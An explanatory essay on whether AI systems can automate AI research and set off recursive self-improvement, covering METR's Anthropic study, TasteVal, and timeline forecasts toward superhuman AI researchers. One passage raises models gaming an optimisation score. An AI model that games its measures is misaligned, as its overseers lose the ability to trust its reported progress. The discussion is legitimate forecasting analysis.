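They also do not choose what is worth studying. People picked thrombin and myoglobin, the cheap protein and the cancer target. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) sorts new ideas into those that combine known concepts, those that explore an existing set of concepts, and those that change the set. It finds that methods for generating ideas mostly produce the first two kinds, and that the field has no standard way to measure how good an idea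 is. Giving a model more papers to read can narrow its ideas, because it relies on the ones it has just read. A judge cannot reliably reward the third kind of idea while the people who build the judge disagree about which of those ideas are good.

Copernicus's theory would probably have done badly under these methods too. A judge trained on the astronomy of 1543 would likely have marked it down because nobody could feel the Earth move. A statistical model would have given little reason to explore further in that direction, since the theory predicted planetary positions no better than Ptolemy's.

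## Whether today's models could find the missing methods themselves

So far, people have come up with the new ways of training models on science. If AI could do that work, a company wouldn't have to choose between scale and new methods. It could buy more chips, run more copies of its best model and have them look for whatever the model lacks. Each improved model would be a better researcher than the one before, a loop that people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Most of the short-timeline forecasts of late 2026 depend on this loop. It will help science only if models can find better training methods and those methods include the ones science needs.

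### Why AI research might suit today's models

Patel thinks a tireless search through plausible recipes would be far more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies mainly want recipes that work. He points out that deep learning has advanced for about fifteen years with little new theory.

Recipes are also fairly easy to test. A researcher changes the network or the data, trains a small model and measures its loss on unseen text, and an agent can do the same thousands of times. This fits Sholto Douglas's claim that someone could have invented the transformer two years early. Its inventors tested it on translation, where it beat the best existing systems, so they didn't need a new kind of measure to see that it was good.

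Patel adds that a better learning algorithm usually helps in more than one area. The transformer went on to predict text and generate images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models became useful in many other subjects. The reasoning-model example is weaker, since the newer reasoning models of 2025 did hardly better than the older ones on Song and colleagues' science questions.

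If a model did match the best human researchers, its speed would matter too. Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion quotes Patel's estimate that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person. Today's models work about ten times as fast as people and could run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, which gives 10 × 168/40 = 42.

The origin of GPT is a harder case for Patel. GPT used the transformer, but Alec Radford also had to decide that it was worth training a network to predict the next piece of text. Loss on unseen text is now the standard test of pretraining, but it was one score among many before anyone knew that lowering it led to general ability. Agents told to improve translation in 2017 would have kept working on translation.

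The methods that sceptics call missing divide in a similar way. Sutskever complains that models learn too little from each attempt, and the obvious test is to give two training methods the same 10,000 attempts and compare the results. Researchers can also test continual learning, as Sutton's group did with a long series of tasks. Patel's argument is strong for both. It is much weaker for a way of rewarding good questions, or of choosing between theories that fit the same observations, because the missing method is the test itself and without it a million agents would have no score to improve.

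### Defining the measure

Cindy Wu made a broader version of this objection on X. Wu argued that before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define it so that a model can't game it, which takes data and training environments. Wu thinks most of the work of building human-level AI is turning vague ideas into something a model can safely optimise, and that Patel skipped this work by assuming that AI would automate the data as well.

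Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text. Others, which don't depend on any particular way of building AI, include the number of open mathematical problems a model can solve and the tests on his November list that use an unfamiliar video game and general relativity.

A search that relies on one measure can miss important methods. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss although o3 was much more capable, so a search guided by loss alone would have missed reasoning models. A search using a mixed list of measures like Patel's would have found them, because they did far better at mathematics. The relativity test comes closest to measuring discovery, but it is the slowest on the list and, judging by attempts to train models on old texts, the hardest to run cleanly.

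To answer the point about data, Patel cited a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, using somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 worth of GPU time. They compared public pretraining datasets from 2019 to 2026 with network architectures from the same years and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining. Most of the gain from data came from better methods of filtering text and generating synthetic text. Patel argues that machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in anything else, so an AI that can do machine-learning research could do it too.

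The finding partly supports Wu's claim that data matters most. It also makes the transformer a less typical example of progress than Patel's essay suggests. The study doesn't measure how much the transformer itself contributed, because that design dates from 2017 and the study compares only refinements from 2019 onward.

It also concerns pretraining, where a filter is good if it improves the loss. Wu's objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, where each environment needs its own definition of success. According to Noahpinion, Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more environments than exist now. That would largely remove the shortage Barnett and colleagues described, at least for tasks where a program can check success.

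Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why even optimists expect AI research to be easier to automate than other sciences. Programs can check code, and AI companies already employ experts who can judge the work. For models to then pick up new fields from little real-world data, the optimists are counting on a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. According to the article, developing one will probably take new paradigms. So models doing AI research would have to find at least one new method before they could do much for the laboratory sciences, although researchers could measure that method's success.

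### What has sped up so far

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 using internal data on training and compute, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's report at length. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

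METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen by 90%, as the index estimates, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

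If progress sped up but compute growth did not, the extra progress came from better algorithms, data or engineering. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether those improvements included a new method in any strong sense, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. McCandlish also repeated METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists them.

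METR listed several ways it could be wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of them: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR also thought that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low. METR remarked that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects (German translation of the summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The result also relies on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz concedes that, with released models alone, one could argue that the trend was unchanged except for a single jump with Claude Mythos.

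Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If they were accurate, making researchers 12 times as productive would have raised the company's pace only 1.7 times, which would mean that some other limit held back most of the extra work.

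Google DeepMind found no such acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that the laboratory's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the laboratory attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

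Google's leaders have since sounded different. On 14 October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, and two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. In an interview that The News International covered in November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A measured index is better evidence than such remarks, especially those made to investors, but things may have changed between the October report's data and the end of November.

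Both companies' measurements could be right. Anthropic may use AI more heavily, or it may have been catching up after a slow start, a possibility METR notes. A second deep investigation at another company would help more than further analysis of the first.

### Choosing experiments and choosing goals

The loop needs models that can decide what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of that skill in *TasteVal* (October 2026), a test with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the results depended more on judgement than on programming. The researchers also recruited 24 experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

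This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models became about ten times as efficient in ten months (2^(10/3) ≈ 10), so the best model of December 2025 would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. Research judgement of this kind has improved very quickly, which counts against the idea that models can't acquire it without a special training signal. *TasteVal* shows that a model can decide which experiment to run next towards an aim, but because the paper supplied the tasks, it leaves open whether the model would have chosen that aim itself.

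Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same distinction. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to use judgement to choose goals.

In *POISE* (March 2026), agents searched for new reinforcement learning algorithms. This kind of search suits Patel's argument, because a researcher can train a small model with each candidate algorithm and compare the scores. But the ranking may not hold at full size. Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes that did better with little compute did worse with a lot, so a company has to repeat the promising runs at much greater cost to find out which algorithms are better. A better formula for weighting attempts also would not by itself help where every attempt fails, since a model still can't learn from eight attempts that all score zero.

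### Why the loop may fade

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that the process can run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In the simplest picture, a loop sustains itself if each gain lets the improved model find another gain at least as large. If each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times the first gain. If each is a tenth as large, the total is about 1.11 times the first. In either case, AI would give progress only a modest boost.

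METR's figures, which came out about six weeks after Naam's essay, suggest a stronger loop. By the same calculation, a 1.7-fold lift requires each gain to lead to another about 0.41 times as large, since 1/(1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7. That is well above Naam's estimate but less than half of what a runaway needs. The comparison is rough because the calculation leaves out delays and the loop could get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Still, someone can believe METR's result without expecting a runaway.

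Naam's reasons, as Noahpinion summarises them, are that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short chunks of the research process, that each increase in ability should speed up research by less than the last, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but that reason has not held up at Anthropic.

The point about short chunks is also getting weaker. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The remaining 74%, done by people, would still limit the pace, so partial automation gives smaller speed-ups than its share of the work suggests, and the last few tasks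 to be automated matter a lot.

Diminishing returns are clearest in spending. According to Patel, the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers each went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, that would be $1.75 million per researcher over a year of 250 working days. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has cost more, and they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find (Noahpinion also summarises their argument). Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow too, with more loss and repetition as a company puts more agents on a problem.

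Ege Erdil, one of the three people who estimated how many tasks reinforcement learning needs, now works at Google DeepMind. He told Patel that he mainly disagrees with the optimists about how much progress is possible with a fixed supply of chips and real data (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They expect better AI to use the same resources so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil gives that a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher estimate.

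Adding automated researchers wouldn't remove the limit that compute places on research, because even a million of them would share the same chips and have to wait to test their ideas. *TasteVal* provides the best answer to this problem so far. If a researcher needs 2.3 times less compute to reach a conclusion, the effect on that task is the same as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, a fixed supply of chips would do the work of 16 times as many after a year. Efficiency probably can't keep doubling for long, because some experiments are only informative at full size.

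What automated research could achieve also depends on how much is left to find. Charlie O'Neill told Patel that he could imagine superintelligence failing to arrive if the current recipe, a transformer plus reinforcement learning, turned out to be close to the best learner that anyone can run on a chip. Even a million excellent researchers would then find little. Sceptics who think language models lack something important should expect there to be more to find. If Sutskever is right that models learn far less from each attempt than people do, a method that fixed this would bring large gains.

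Toby Ord's doubts are about the first step of research, asking a good question. He expected AI to learn proof long before it learned to ask good questions, and in AI research, Radford's choice to train on text depended on asking one. Ord also estimates that large gains from reinforcement learning take a million times more compute. If he is right, a company that only scales up its current methods won't get the excellent automated researcher that is supposed to find new ones.

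### The forecasts and what drives them

| Who | Forecast | Premise that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI researcher better than the best people, probably in 2027; a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can do all white-collar work | The speed-up inside Anthropic is real and will grow |
| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years; as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI research is checkable, and its discoveries are general |
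| Mowshowitz | Less than a 50% chance of the superhuman AI researcher in 2027; would be surprised to see nothing close by the end of 2028 | The same evidence, with more allowance for noise |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance before 2029 of AI more competent than any human expert; a median of 2040 for full automation | Better software can't feed on itself for long while chips and real data stay fixed |

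The first forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI as a superhuman researcher once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Their earliest date, February 2027, comes from fitting their own model to METR's figures, and their latest, the middle of 2028, comes from extrapolating what staff say about their productivity.

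Much of the change in forecasts since the summer comes from one report whose main evidence is secret. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Earlier, at the end of 2025, the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but swings this large show how little data there is behind any single date.

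The group's other key assumption is about research judgement. When fitted to METR's figures, the model usually estimates that AI's judgement already matched a middling human researcher's in September 2026, and it extrapolates the trend upwards. *TasteVal* makes that estimate plausible for choosing experiments. But if choosing goals is a separate skill that improves more slowly, as Anthropic's description suggests, the extrapolation gives too early a date.

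Patel relies less on METR and more on the similarity between AI research and mathematics. He expects an automated researcher to make as much progress in one year as companies made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. METR found that the pace doubled, so it would have to triple again to match his forecast. In the simple picture of the loop, a sixfold pace means each gain must lead to another about 0.83 times as large, roughly twice the 0.41 that fits METR's figures. His later date for other fields allows for the time between automating AI research and automating every expert's job. That date could still be too early for the laboratory sciences, where progress has to wait for experiments even with an excellent method.

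Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly over the fixed supply of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Patel that the weaknesses of current systems, such as learning too little from data, would disappear quickly once AI research was fully automated. Erdil thinks the gains from automating research would probably run out first. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts it at 20%. Patel notes that neither regards this as a huge difference.

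Ord's two arguments imply an order of events and a price, but not a year. If they are right, AI should keep improving at whatever companies can score, but improve much more slowly at deciding what to score next. That would push back every date in the table that covers science as a whole.

Some of this will soon be easier to judge, because forecasts for 2027 differ. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects that by then AI can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
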